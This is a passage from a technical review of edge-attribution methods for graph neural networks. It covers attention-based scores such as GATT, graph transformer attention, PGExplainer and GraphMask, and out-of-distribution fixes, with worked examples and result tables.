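Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Finding other weights for one input doesn't show that a trained attention mechanism could use them for all inputs. The alternative weights in the example work for this node, but they ignore blue neighbours, so they would also label a node with one red and five blue neighbours "more red". When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce alternative weights, those weights did poorly on a diagnostic test of their usefulness.

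They also compare a model with one whose attention weights are all equal. Veličković and colleagues had already made this comparison for a GAT on a dataset of protein interactions. The GAT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.973, while the same architecture with equal weights scored 0.934. Learned attention helped, but most of the performance didn't depend on it.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks the more practical question of why anyone who wants faithful scores for the inputs should prefer attention to gradients and other methods designed for that purpose. In recent work on graphs, *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a consensus that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions, while *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) calls the matter contested. However, much of the evidence behind both descriptions comes from language models, and researchers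 who used attention as a baseline for GNNs usually tested only a crude version of it.

### From averages to GATT

Attention weights can be turned into edge scores by averaging each edge's weights over all layers and heads. The original GNNExplainer experiments and later comparisons used this average. It can include weights that don't affect the prediction. When a two-layer GAT classifies node $c$ in the path $a$–$b$–$c$, the second-layer weight on the message from $a$ to $b$ has no effect on $c$, but the average counts it as much as the first-layer weight, which does affect $c$.

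Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, proposed a method called GATT that counts only the weights on routes to the target node. They arrange these routes in a computation tree, with the target at the root and each node's neighbours, including the node itself, one level further down. A node that can reach the target by several routes appears several times. GATT works as follows:

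1. Find every place where the arc appears in the tree.
2. At each place, multiply the arc's attention weight by the weights of all later messages on the way to the target.
3. Add up the results.

Their example comes from a two-layer GAT on the Infection task. The arc from node 40 to node 27, the target, appears twice in the tree. In the second layer its weight is 0.25. In the first layer its weight is 0.9, but that message then has to pass through node 27's message to itself, which also has a weight of 0.25. The score is

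$$0.25+0.25\times 0.9=0.475.$$

A plain average would be 0.575, mostly because of a first-layer weight that the next layer reduces to a quarter.

A program doesn't need to build the tree. Let $A^{(m)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $m$, where the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is the weight that node $j$ gives to the message from $i$. For a network with $L$ layers and a target $v$, the score of the arc from $i$ to $j$ is

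$$\phi^{v}_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{L}\big[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vj}\,\big[A^{(m)}\big]_{ji}.$$

When $m=L$, the product in the first bracket is empty and is taken to be the identity matrix. The first bracket sums over all routes from $j$ to the target, so the program can compute it once and reuse it for every arc into $j$. The calculation is deterministic and has no hyperparameters.

These products resemble the walk scores of the previous section, but leave out the node features and the learned matrices $W$. GATT therefore accounts for dilution but not for the content of the messages. In the one-layer Toy A, its scores are just the attention weights, so the blue and grey edges still tie.

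The scores also have a fixed total. The weights at each node add up to 1, so each layer contributes exactly 1 to the sum over all arcs, including self-loops. A three-layer GAT always has a total of 3, so the total of its GATT scores, unlike that of integrated gradients, does not depend on the size of the output.

The shape of the graph can determine much of the ranking. If all weights in the path example are equal, node $c$ gives 1/2 each to $b$ and itself, and $b$ gives 1/3 each to $a$, $c$ and itself. GATT then scores $b\to c$ at 0.75 and $a\to b$ at 0.17, while averaging the attention weights across layers gives 0.50 and 0.33. The edge near the target scores more than four times as high under GATT, even though the network has learned no preference between neighbours. This is reasonable, since nearby edges appear on more routes, but a good result for GATT may therefore depend little on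 the learned attention. Running the same formula with equal weights would separate the effect of the graph's shape from that of the learned attention, but Shin and colleagues didn't include this comparison.

### The attention-reduction test

To measure faithfulness, Shin and colleagues chose 100 target nodes in each of seven datasets. For every edge that could affect a target, they set the edge's coefficient $e_{ij}$ to zero before the softmax and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They calculated the Pearson correlation between these drops and the edge scores, which is 1 if the drops rise exactly linearly with the scores and near 0 if there is no linear relationship.

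The datasets were four citation networks and three networks of university web pages. The following results are for two-layer models with one attention head.

| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, average | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
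| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For the original GAT, GATT is clearly better than averaging. The GATv2 results don't support Shin and colleagues' broader conclusion that attention-based GNNs are "highly explainable" when the weights are processed properly. On Cora, GATv2 was about as accurate as GAT (83% versus 82%), but GATT's correlation was only 0.10 for GATv2, compared with 0.85 for GAT. For SuperGAT, a third attention architecture, it was 0.13 or 0.17 on the same dataset, depending on the variant. For a three-layer GATv2 on Wisconsin, GATT's correlation was slightly lower than that of random scores.

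Even for GAT, a high Pearson correlation doesn't always mean the edges are ranked well. On Arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers, the Pearson correlation was 0.78, but Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.26. A few edges with high scores and large effects can make the Pearson correlation high even when the rest are poorly ordered.

Shin and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify edges whose reduction changed the predicted class. GATT did well on both architectures, with an AUROC on Cora of 0.98 for GAT and 0.96 for GATv2. But some of the study's AUROC values probably rest on few cases. Random scores should have an AUROC near 0.5, yet they had 0.13 on Pubmed with GATv2, which suggests that very few edges there changed a prediction.

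In their ablations on Cora with a two-layer GAT, just adding up an edge's weights wherever it appears in the tree gave a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the full method and 0.18 for averaging. Most of the improvement over averaging therefore came from using the tree to select and count the weights. Multiplying by the later weights mattered more in three-layer models, where it raised the correlation on Pubmed from 0.42 to 0.85.

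The test has a serious flaw, because setting a coefficient to zero doesn't remove the edge. The softmax uses $\exp(e_{ij})$, and $\exp(0)=1$. Suppose a node has six neighbours, all with coefficient 0. Each has a weight of 1/6, and setting any coefficient to zero changes nothing, so the test shows no effect. If all six coefficients are 3 instead, the weights are still 1/6 and the model's output is the same, but setting one to zero lowers its weight to about 0.01. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore get different test results.

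Setting a negative coefficient to zero before the softmax raises the edge's attention weight. For example, if one coefficient is −2 and the other five are 0, setting the first to zero raises its weight from 0.03 to 0.17. The test would then measure the effect of strengthening the message rather than weakening it.

Shin and colleagues chose this test to avoid out-of-distribution graphs. They also decided against zeroing the weight after the softmax, because the remaining weights would no longer add up to 1, as attention weights always do in normal use. These are fair concerns, but deleting the edge and recomputing the softmax over the remaining neighbours also gives weights that add up to 1. Deleting a single edge from a large citation network would also usually leave a graph close to the original.

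The test may also favour attention scores. At any one node, a message with a high weight has a high coefficient, so setting that coefficient to zero tends to cause a larger change. This could also contribute to the gap between GAT and GATv2. GAT applies LeakyReLU last, which shrinks negative coefficients to a fifth of their size, while GATv2 applies it before the learned vector, so its negative coefficients aren't shrunk in this way. Shin and colleagues instead suggest that GAT's weights are more predictable because every node ranks its neighbours in the same order, but their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

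Learned masks also cause problems when they are applied before the softmax. *ATEX-CF* (2026) points out that the softmax scales the mask's gradient by $\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})$, which is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.01 when the attention weight is 0.99. An edge that dominates its node can therefore have almost no gradient, and its mask may barely move during gradient descent.

### Comparison with other explainers

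The faithfulness experiments compare GATT only with averaging and random scores, so they can't show whether GATT is more faithful than gradients or GNNExplainer. Shin and colleagues made that wider comparison on planted edges in three-layer models, scoring each method by AUROC.

| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | Infection, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.863 |
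| Averaged attention | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.963 | 0.771 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.623 | 0.895 | 0.526 | 0.725 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.947 | 0.523 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.717 | 0.500 | 0.818 |
| GraphMask | 0.532 | 0.686 | 0.512 | 0.536 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.992 | 0.506 |
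| Random | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.498 | 0.500 |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. FastDnX explains a simpler network trained to imitate the original. All the methods here explained the same trained models, so the comparison is fairer than in the 2019 GNNExplainer experiments, where the attention scores came from a separate GAT.

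GATT ranked first on Infection for both models. On BA-Shapes it was level with the plain gradient and behind FastDnX. Shin and colleagues noticed that GATT favoured edges close to the target even within a house motif, which fits a known weakness of the dataset discussed in a later section. The Infection result is more informative, and it also shows that a more accurate model can have less useful attention. GATv2 predicted 99.9% of the test nodes correctly and GAT 92.7%, yet GATT's AUROC was lower for GATv2 than for GAT.

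GATT is post-hoc in the sense used here because it only processes the attention weights of a trained network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise classes attention visualisation as mainly post-hoc, and argues that only intervening on a component can establish that it drives the output. Shin and colleagues put GATT in a different category from post-hoc methods because attention is part of the model. The more practical difference is that GATT works only on attention models, so a bank with a GCN or a GIN can't use it.

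### Graph transformers

Graph transformers also use attention, but they usually let every node attend to every other node. Their attention weights therefore score pairs of nodes, and many of those pairs are not joined by an edge.

El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, averaged the attention weights over heads and multiplied the matrices of successive layers. They tested how well the largest combined weights recovered the edges of seven node-classification datasets. The F1 score was below 4% on every dataset when attention was unrestricted, and ranged from 28% to 86% when the model had a built-in preference for nearby nodes.

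The low scores are not very surprising, because the unrestricted model's update rule contains no information about the edges. Deleting an edge would change nothing in the model, so the only faithful score for every edge is zero. Attention can still reveal other things about the model. El and colleagues found that a few "reference nodes" received attention from all the others, and suggested that the model classified nodes by comparing them with those reference nodes.

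On datasets where neighbours tend to belong to different classes, the two kinds of model reached similar accuracy with very different attention patterns. This resembles Jain and Wallace's finding, though here the patterns came from separately trained networks. The models had at most two layers and two heads. El and colleagues also caution that multiplying attention matrices may miss the effects of nonlinearities.

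Their product also leaves out the residual connections, through which each node carries its old state into the next layer. Attention rollout, an older method for transformers, includes them by adding the identity matrix $I$ in each layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\tilde A=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\tfrac12\big(A^{(\ell)}+I\big).$$

Rollout estimates how much of each input node's state reaches each final state, but it doesn't score the individual edges along the way. *BiScale-GTR* (2026) uses rollout to score fragments of molecules and then colours the atoms in each fragment. Like GATT, rollout ignores the content of the messages.

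Chakraborty and Minary (2025), in *DARTS-GT*, instead switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. They report that the heads with the most striking attention patterns did not necessarily affect the prediction most. Some heads with broad attention had little effect, while some with sparse patterns were decisive. Their method scores heads and nodes rather than edges, so a chemist who wants to know which bonds a graph transformer relied on would still need to remove or mask the bonds.

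## Masks predicted by a second network: PGExplainer and GraphMask

GNNExplainer optimises a separate edge mask for every prediction, starting from random weights each time. An amortised explainer instead trains a small second network on many predictions. The trained network then computes a mask for a new graph from the GNN's node states, without further optimisation.

One reason to predict masks with a second network is speed. In Lu and colleagues' timings on Mutagenicity, training PGExplainer, the best-known amortised method, saves time overall only after about 700 graphs. It would therefore save a lot of time for a bank that has to explain thousands of flagged accounts, but none for a chemist with one puzzling molecule.

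The other reason is that a mask fitted to a single prediction can exploit shortcuts. In Toy A, a single red edge preserves the class "more red than blue", so a method that minimises the number of edges for this prediction may return only that edge, although the model added up all six. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, call this hindsight bias. A network that has to apply one rule to thousands of predictions has less opportunity to find such shortcuts.

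*Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) uses a single objective to describe most explainers that are trained across a dataset. Its attribution term rewards subgraphs that lead the model to the target class, and its information term limits how much of the graph they contain. Without the information term, the full graph would be an optimal answer. The survey covers several kinds of generator, including diffusion models, which learn to recover an explanation from a noisy graph, and reinforcement learning methods, which add one neighbouring edge at a time. PGExplainer belongs to the simplest kind, which predicts a weight for each existing edge.

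### How PGExplainer scores an edge

Luo and colleagues compute the score of an edge from the final states of its two end nodes. Write $z_i$ for the state of node $i$ after the GNN's last layer. For graph classification and for the classification of a node $v$, the scores are

$$\omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i;z_j])\qquad\text{and}\qquad \omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i;z_j;z_v]),$$

where the semicolons join vectors end to end and $\Psi$ stands for the parameters of the second network. Node classification needs the extra input because the same edge can matter for one target and not for another. The network has a single hidden layer of 64 units, and its size does not depend on the size of the graph.

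The score $\omega_{ij}$ can be any real number, and $\theta_{ij}=\sigma(\omega_{ij})$ is the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. Sampling edges as simply present or absent would block gradient descent, since a small change in the probability usually leaves the sample unchanged. PGExplainer therefore samples a weight between 0 and 1 from the binary concrete distribution:

$$\hat e_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+\omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1).$$

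The randomness comes from $\epsilon$, so the weight is a smooth function of the score. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. For an edge with $\omega=2$, whose probability is 0.88, two draws of $\epsilon$ give these weights:

| Draw | $\tau=5$ | $\tau=2$ | $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon=0.5$ | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| $\epsilon=0.05$ | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

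At any temperature, the weight exceeds 0.5 in 88% of draws. At low temperatures, the samples resemble real graphs but the gradients are poor. Luo and colleagues found that fairly high temperatures worked well, and lowered $\tau$ from 5 to 2 during training. Even at $\tau = 2$, an edge needs a score of about 5.9 before its typical weight reaches 0.95, so the GNN evaluates graphs with partially weighted edges for most of training.

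Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the GNN on each training graph, or on each target node's neighbourhood, and store the final node states and class probabilities.
2. Compute $\omega_{ij}$ for every edge with the second network.
3. Sample $K$ weighted graphs and run the GNN on each.
4. Compare the new class probabilities with the stored ones, and add size and entropy penalties like those of GNNExplainer.
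5. Update $\Psi$ by gradient descent, leaving the GNN fixed, and return to step 2.

Luo and colleagues trained PGExplainer for 30 epochs with a learning rate of 0.003, a size weight of 0.05 and an entropy weight of 1. For a new graph, PGExplainer skips the sampling and ranks the edges by $\omega_{ij}$.

The comparison in step 4 is a cross-entropy over all $C$ classes:

$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_\Phi(Y=c\mid G)\,\log P_\Phi(Y=c\mid \hat G^{(k)}).$$

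The cross-entropy is smallest when the masked graph reproduces the original probabilities, so unlike GNNExplainer's single-class version, it also penalises a mask that makes the model more confident. In Toy A, the three red edges alone raise the probability from 0.88 to 0.95, and the cross-entropy is 0.406. Adding the blue edge restores 0.88 and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.365. For this node, the blue edge is worth keeping if the size weight is below 0.041, whereas GNNExplainer would drop it at any size weight.

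The paper also proposes two optional penalties that its main experiments don't use. One applies only when the sampled weights add up to more than a chosen budget. The other penalizes differences in weight between edges that share a node, to keep explanations connected. In a version of BA-Shapes with extra noisy edges, the second penalty produced a connected subgraph where the plain method had picked separate pieces of the house, but the evidence is a picture of a single case.

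### What the second network can and can't distinguish

Two edges with the same inputs must get the same score. In Toy B, PGExplainer therefore has to keep the edges to both interchangeable red neighbours or to neither, whereas GNNExplainer chooses between them arbitrarily.

The same property causes problems when the final states omit information that PGExplainer needs. Toy A is a single sum over neighbours with no messages from nodes to themselves. Each coloured neighbour is connected only to the central node, whose feature is 0, so every neighbour has a final state of 0 whatever its colour. PGExplainer therefore receives identical inputs for all six edges and gives them identical scores, even though a gradient or removing edges one at a time would separate them perfectly. If each node also sends a message to itself, the neighbours' final states are +1, −1 and 0, and PGExplainer can tell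 the colours apart. A poor result from PGExplainer may therefore mean that the final states lack the needed information, not that the model ignored the edges.

### Results and replication

In Luo and colleagues' 2020 experiments, PGExplainer had the highest AUROC on all six datasets, four for node classification and two for graph classification (BA-2Motifs and the mutagenicity molecules). The relative gain over the strongest baseline was up to 13.0% for node classification and up to 24.7% for graph classification. The large speed-up they reported over GNNExplainer excludes the time needed to train PGExplainer. They justify this omission by showing that a handful of training examples already gave fairly good scores. They trained on between one and five examples, and on 30, and found that more examples raised the AUROC and reduced its variation between runs.

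These datasets suit a shared scoring network particularly well because the planted edges have the same form in every house or cycle, so an edge rule learned from some of them applies to the rest. A shared network may help less when the reasons for predictions vary more. Performance also depends on the architecture of the GNN being explained. In the earlier BA-Shapes comparison, PGExplainer did well on a GAT but no better than chance on a GATv2.

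NeurIPS reviewers asked Luo and colleagues to make their work reproducible and to avoid the phrase "global explanations". The second request is fair because, although the predictions share one scoring network, each mask explains a single prediction and doesn't describe a rule that the model follows across the dataset.

Holdijk and colleagues later reimplemented the method in PyTorch and published a replication study. According to a copy of the original code's README in Lustrewilkin's *PGExplainer*, the replication used different GCN models. Differences between the original and replicated scores may therefore come from the models being explained as well as from the explainer.

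Users now often run PGExplainer through a library. PyTorch Geometric's version, *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.PGExplainer*, must be trained before it can return an explanation. The library's example sets the explanation type to "phenomenon", which makes the dataset's label the target instead of the model's own prediction. The two targets differ only when the model is wrong. In those cases, the example trains the explainer to find edges that would support the correct class, while the original loss trains it to find the edges behind the mistake.

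### A use in mathematics: quiver mutation

Researchers can also use edge scores to form a hypothesis, which they then test by other means. *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* (He, Jenne et al., 2025) uses PGExplainer this way on a classification problem in algebra.

A quiver is a directed graph that may have several parallel arrows between two vertices, but no loops and no pairs of opposite arrows. Mutation at a vertex $j$ turns one quiver into another in three steps:

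1. For every path $i\to j\to k$, add an arrow $i\to k$.
2. Reverse every arrow that touches $j$.
3. Cancel any pairs of opposite arrows.

Mutating the path $i\to j\to k$ at $j$ gives the triangle $i\to k\to j\to i$. Mutating the triangle at $j$ adds an arrow $k\to i$, which cancels $i\to k$, and restores the original path. Two quivers are in the same mutation class if a sequence of mutations turns one into the other. These classes matter in the theory of cluster algebras, which has links to geometry and physics. Deciding whether two quivers share a class is hard in general, but for some classes mathematicians have found short lists of patterns that settle the question.

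He et al. trained a four-layer GIN, modified to handle arrow directions, to sort quivers into six types. The training set had about 70,000 quivers with at most ten vertices. Type $A$ contains the quivers that mutate to a line of vertices, type $D$ those that mutate to a line with a fork at one end, and type $\tilde D$ those that mutate to a line with a fork at both ends. The model was 99.2% accurate on quivers with 11 vertices, but its accuracy fell to 89.1% at 20 vertices, perhaps because four layers can't detect long cycles.

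The researchers began with type $D$, for which Vatne had proved a complete description in 2010. Quivers of this type fall into four subtypes, each with a characteristic pattern attached to pieces of type $A$. In one subtype, the pattern is a directed central cycle whose edges may carry extra triangles called spikes. The researchers trained PGExplainer on 1,000 quivers and looked at its scores for examples of each subtype. The highest scores were mostly on the edges of Vatne's patterns, although the training labels did not identify subtypes.

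Some edges at the far end of the quiver also scored highly. Many quivers of type $\tilde D$ have a type-$D$ pattern at each end, so the model has to check both ends to separate the two types. The high scores at first looked like a mistake because the known theorem did not need this second check, since one such pattern is enough to identify type $D$ among the classes Vatne considered.

He and colleagues then removed the high-scoring edges from all 32,066 test quivers of type $D$. If the model relied on the patterns, it should predict type $A$ from the remaining type-$A$ pieces.

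| Prediction after removal | Share of quivers |
|---|---|
| Type $A$ | 46.5% |
| Type $E$ | 44.4% |
| Type $D$, unchanged | 8.0% |
| Type $\tilde A$ or $\tilde D$ | 1.0% |

The class changed in 92% of cases, but to the expected one in only about half of them. He and colleagues suggest that many of the damaged quivers were out of distribution. They find it unsurprising that the model assigned these to type $E$, the only one of the six types that includes quivers with infinite mutation classes. They also acknowledge that the scores may have been inexact. Removing the same number of low-scoring edges would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

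Because edge scores are easy to misread, the researchers also examined the model's hidden states. A linear classifier identified Vatne's four subtypes from the states after the third layer with 99.7% accuracy.

For type $\tilde D$, these hidden states were more useful than the edge scores. Many $\tilde D$ quivers are two type-$D$ quivers joined through a piece of type $A$, and He and colleagues set these "paired" quivers aside. The third-layer hidden states of the rest formed two clear clusters. When they inspected examples from each cluster, with edges coloured by PGExplainer, they noticed that the quivers in one cluster had a single central cycle and those in the other had two. From this they wrote down a full list of subtypes and conjectured that it described the whole class.

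The proof has two parts and uses no machine learning. The first gives explicit mutations that turn every quiver on the list into a standard $\tilde D$ quiver, so all of them belong to the class. The second checks each subtype and shows that mutating a listed quiver at any vertex gives another listed quiver. Since every quiver in the class can be reached by mutations from the standard one, the list is complete.

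After circulating the finished paper, the researchers learned that Henrich had proved an equivalent result in 2011 in different terms, so they had independently rediscovered a known theorem. Because the result is proved, it holds even if the edge scores were unfaithful. Misleading scores could only have led to a conjecture that failed. A bank explaining why it flagged an account has no comparable proof, so its explanation depends on the scores being faithful.

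### GraphMask: a gate for every message

GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, scores the messages of each layer separately. For the message $m_{uv}^{(k)}$ from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$, a small network computes a gate

$$z_{uv}^{(k)}=g_\pi\big(h_u^{(k-1)},\,h_v^{(k-1)},\,m_{uv}^{(k)}\big),$$

and the masked model uses

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)}=z_{uv}^{(k)}\,m_{uv}^{(k)}+\big(1-z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\,b^{(k)}.$$

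A gate of 1 leaves the message unchanged, and a gate of 0 replaces it with a learned baseline vector $b^{(k)}$ shared across the layer. The gate depends only on information available to the GNN when it computed the message. PGExplainer instead uses the states after the last layer, which already reflect everything the model did with the edge. In Toy A, GraphMask takes the neighbours' colours as input, so it can separate the edges that PGExplainer can't.

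The baseline is needed because a message can affect the output just by being present. Suppose a model adds up the messages from a node's neighbours and receives 6 from each of three red neighbours, 4 from a blue one and 5 from each of two grey ones. The total is 32, and the model compares it with 30, the total for six neutral messages. Setting the grey messages to zero lowers the total to 22 and reverses the decision, although the grey neighbours carry no information about colour. Replacing them with a baseline of 5 leaves the total at 32 and the decision unchanged.

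GraphMask's scores show which messages carry content that the baseline can't supply, so an edge whose mere existence matters may get a score of 0. For example, a model that only counts a node's neighbours might receive the message 1 along every edge. With a baseline of 1, GraphMask could replace all the messages without changing the output and give every edge a score of 0, even though deleting any edge would change the count.

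### Hard gates and the constraint

A soft mask with a weight of 0.01 does not guarantee that a message has no effect, because later layers can amplify what remains. GraphMask therefore uses the hard concrete distribution, which can produce exact zeros and ones but still has usable gradients. It first samples a number $s$ between 0 and 1, as PGExplainer does, then stretches the range and cuts off the ends:

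$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\gamma}{\tau}\right),\qquad z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;s(r-l)+l)\big),$$

with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, $l<0$ and $r>1$. If $l=-0.1$ and $r=1.1$, a sample of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then exactly 0, while 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then exactly 1.

The second network outputs the parameter $\gamma$ for each message, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues add 2 to it so that the gates start open. With their temperature of 1/3 and the limits above, a gate has a 94% chance of being nonzero when $\gamma$ is 2 after this addition. A message's score is the probability that its gate is nonzero.

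GraphMask then looks for the smallest number of open gates that keeps the output nearly the same:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi,b}\;\sum_{G\in\mathcal D}\Big(\sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)}\mathbf 1\big[z_{uv}^{(k)}\neq 0\big]+\lambda\big(D[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)]-\beta\big)\Big).$$

Here $D$ measures how far the masked model's output is from the original, and $\beta$ is the tolerated difference, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues set to 0.03. During training, the expected number of open gates replaces the exact count. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the difference exceeds $\beta$, which gives more weight to matching the original output, and falls when the difference is below $\beta$, which allows more gates to close.

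GraphMask users set a limit on how much the output may change, which is easier to interpret than GNNExplainer's penalty per edge, whose appropriate value depends on the scale of the logits. But a single $\lambda$ enforces the limit over the whole dataset, so the change in an individual prediction can exceed it. Before treating the closed messages as unnecessary for a particular prediction, a user should run the masked model and check that the prediction has not changed.

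Training all the gates at once proved difficult. Schlichtkrull and colleagues started with the top layer and added the lower ones in stages.

### Testing the hindsight argument

The synthetic test resembles Toy A, except that the colours belong to edges. Each graph is a star with six to twelve edges leading to a central node, and a query specifies two colours, $x$ and $y$. A one-layer GNN predicted without error whether there were more $x$ edges than $y$ edges. Schlichtkrull and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it kept all $x$ and $y$ edges and no others, since the model has to count both.

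| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each prediction | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges that can be removed without changing the prediction. The information bottleneck method, adapted from image models, replaces parts of messages with random noise. Recall is the share of the correct edges that a method keeps.

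The methods that optimised one prediction at a time usually kept a single $x$ edge when $x$ was in the majority. Otherwise, they could drop every edge, because the model also predicts "not more" for an empty graph.

Amortised GraphMask can't do this, because its gate for a $y$ edge depends on the colours and the query but not on how many other edges there are. If it closed the gates of $y$ edges, a star with two $x$ edges and three $y$ edges would get the wrong answer. The gate has the same inputs in a star where the $y$ edges make no difference, so it has to stay open in both. The two versions of GraphMask use the same gates and objective, so comparing them isolates this effect.

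Despite their low recall, the other methods give a correct answer to someone who wants the smallest sufficient set, because one $x$ edge is sufficient for the prediction. The test shows that such a set can be a poor description of how the model reached its answer. The test is also harder on integrated gradients than on GraphMask, because it applies one threshold to graphs of different sizes, and the size of integrated gradients' scores varied with the number of edges. Ranking the edges within each graph might have given integrated gradients a better result. GraphMask doesn't do well on every planted-edge test either. In the earlier GATT comparison, its AUROC on BA-Shapes was near chance.

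### Two language models

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also applied GraphMask to a question-answering model that must combine facts from several documents. The nodes in its graph are mentions of people, places and other entities. Edges join mentions that match as text, appear in the same document or refer to the same thing according to an automatic tool, and a fourth kind of edge joins all remaining pairs. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages across three layers, and accuracy fell by only 0.4%. Five runs with different random seeds agreed fairly well on which messages to keep, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

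The methods disagreed about which layer mattered.

| Method | Share in the bottom layer |
|---|---|
| GraphMask, amortised (kept messages) | 51.6% |
| Integrated gradients (total score) | 11.3% |
| GNNExplainer (total score) | 4.3% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each prediction (kept messages) | 0.4% |

Dropping all the messages in the bottom layer reduced accuracy by 26%, while dropping those in the top layer reduced it by 7%. This supports the amortised version on a real model, without assuming in advance which edges are correct. However, the check is coarse, because removing a whole layer is a drastic change and gives little evidence about individual edges.

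The kept messages also showed more detail than an earlier test that removed one kind of edge at a time. That test had suggested that edges between mentions of the same thing added little. GraphMask kept some of these edges, but only 2.3% of those it kept also joined mentions with matching text, compared with 32.4% in the full dataset. The model apparently used them in harder cases, such as linking a pronoun to a name, which may be too rare to affect average accuracy much.

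The second model performs semantic role labelling, which means finding who did what to whom in a sentence. Its graph links words by their grammatical relations. A version that combined a GNN layer with an LSTM, a network that reads the sentence in order, needed only 4% of its messages, and its F1 fell by 0.62%. A version without the LSTM needed 16%, and its F1 fell by 0.79%. The difference in messages needed makes sense because the LSTM already carries information between nearby words.

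This model also has built-in gates that multiply each message by a number between 0 and 1, much as attention does. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped the messages with unusually low gate values, 42% of the total, F1 fell by 16.1%. The gates were scaling messages, and a low value didn't mean a message was unimportant. GraphMask has an advantage in this comparison because it replaces the messages it removes with a trained baseline, but the gap is large. It removed 96% of the messages with a small fraction of that drop in F1.

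### Masked graphs that look unlike the training data

Amortisation does not solve the out-of-distribution problem described for GNNExplainer, because PGExplainer also learns from the GNN's output on graphs with weighted edges or with most edges removed. In BA-2Motifs, a graph has 25 nodes and about 26 edges, so a perfect explanation that keeps only the house leaves six edges and 20 isolated nodes. The GNN's training data contains no such graph. If the GNN misclassifies the isolated house, the loss will penalise the explainer for selecting the correct edges.

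GraphMask's baseline addresses part of the problem by keeping the number of messages at each node unchanged. Another approach is to give the explanation subgraph realistic surroundings before running the GNN.

MixupExplainer (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) takes those surroundings from a second graph in the dataset. It removes the second graph's explanation, joins the rest to the explanation being tested, and checks whether the GNN still predicts the first graph's class. In BA-2Motifs, this would attach the house to another graph's base, which restores a normal size and shape. The step can be added to the training of GNNExplainer or PGExplainer, and the paper reports that it improved both methods' recovery of the correct edges.

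The method works only if what remains of the second graph, after the mask removes its explanation, doesn't affect the GNN's prediction. Early in training, the mask may miss that graph's cycle and leave it in the remainder. The mixed graph then contains both a house and a cycle, which never occurs in BA-2Motifs, and the GNN's prediction on it is no more reliable than its prediction on an isolated house.

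ProxyExplainer (2024) trains a graph generator to produce the surroundings instead of borrowing them. The generator is trained to produce a "proxy" graph that resembles the training data and preserves the information in the explanation. The paper reports more accurate explanations than earlier methods, but the approach adds another trained network between the edge scores and the model. If the generator adds a pattern that itself favours the predicted class, the explainer can score well even when the edges it selected contributed nothing.

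## Edges that act together: Shapley values and smallest deletions

Removing one edge at a time gives both edges of Toy B a score of 0, because either red neighbour is enough for the full output. Several methods therefore test edges in groups. Shapley values average an edge's effect over every group of other edges it could be added to, and counterfactual methods search for the smallest group whose removal changes the prediction.

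### The Shapley value of an edge

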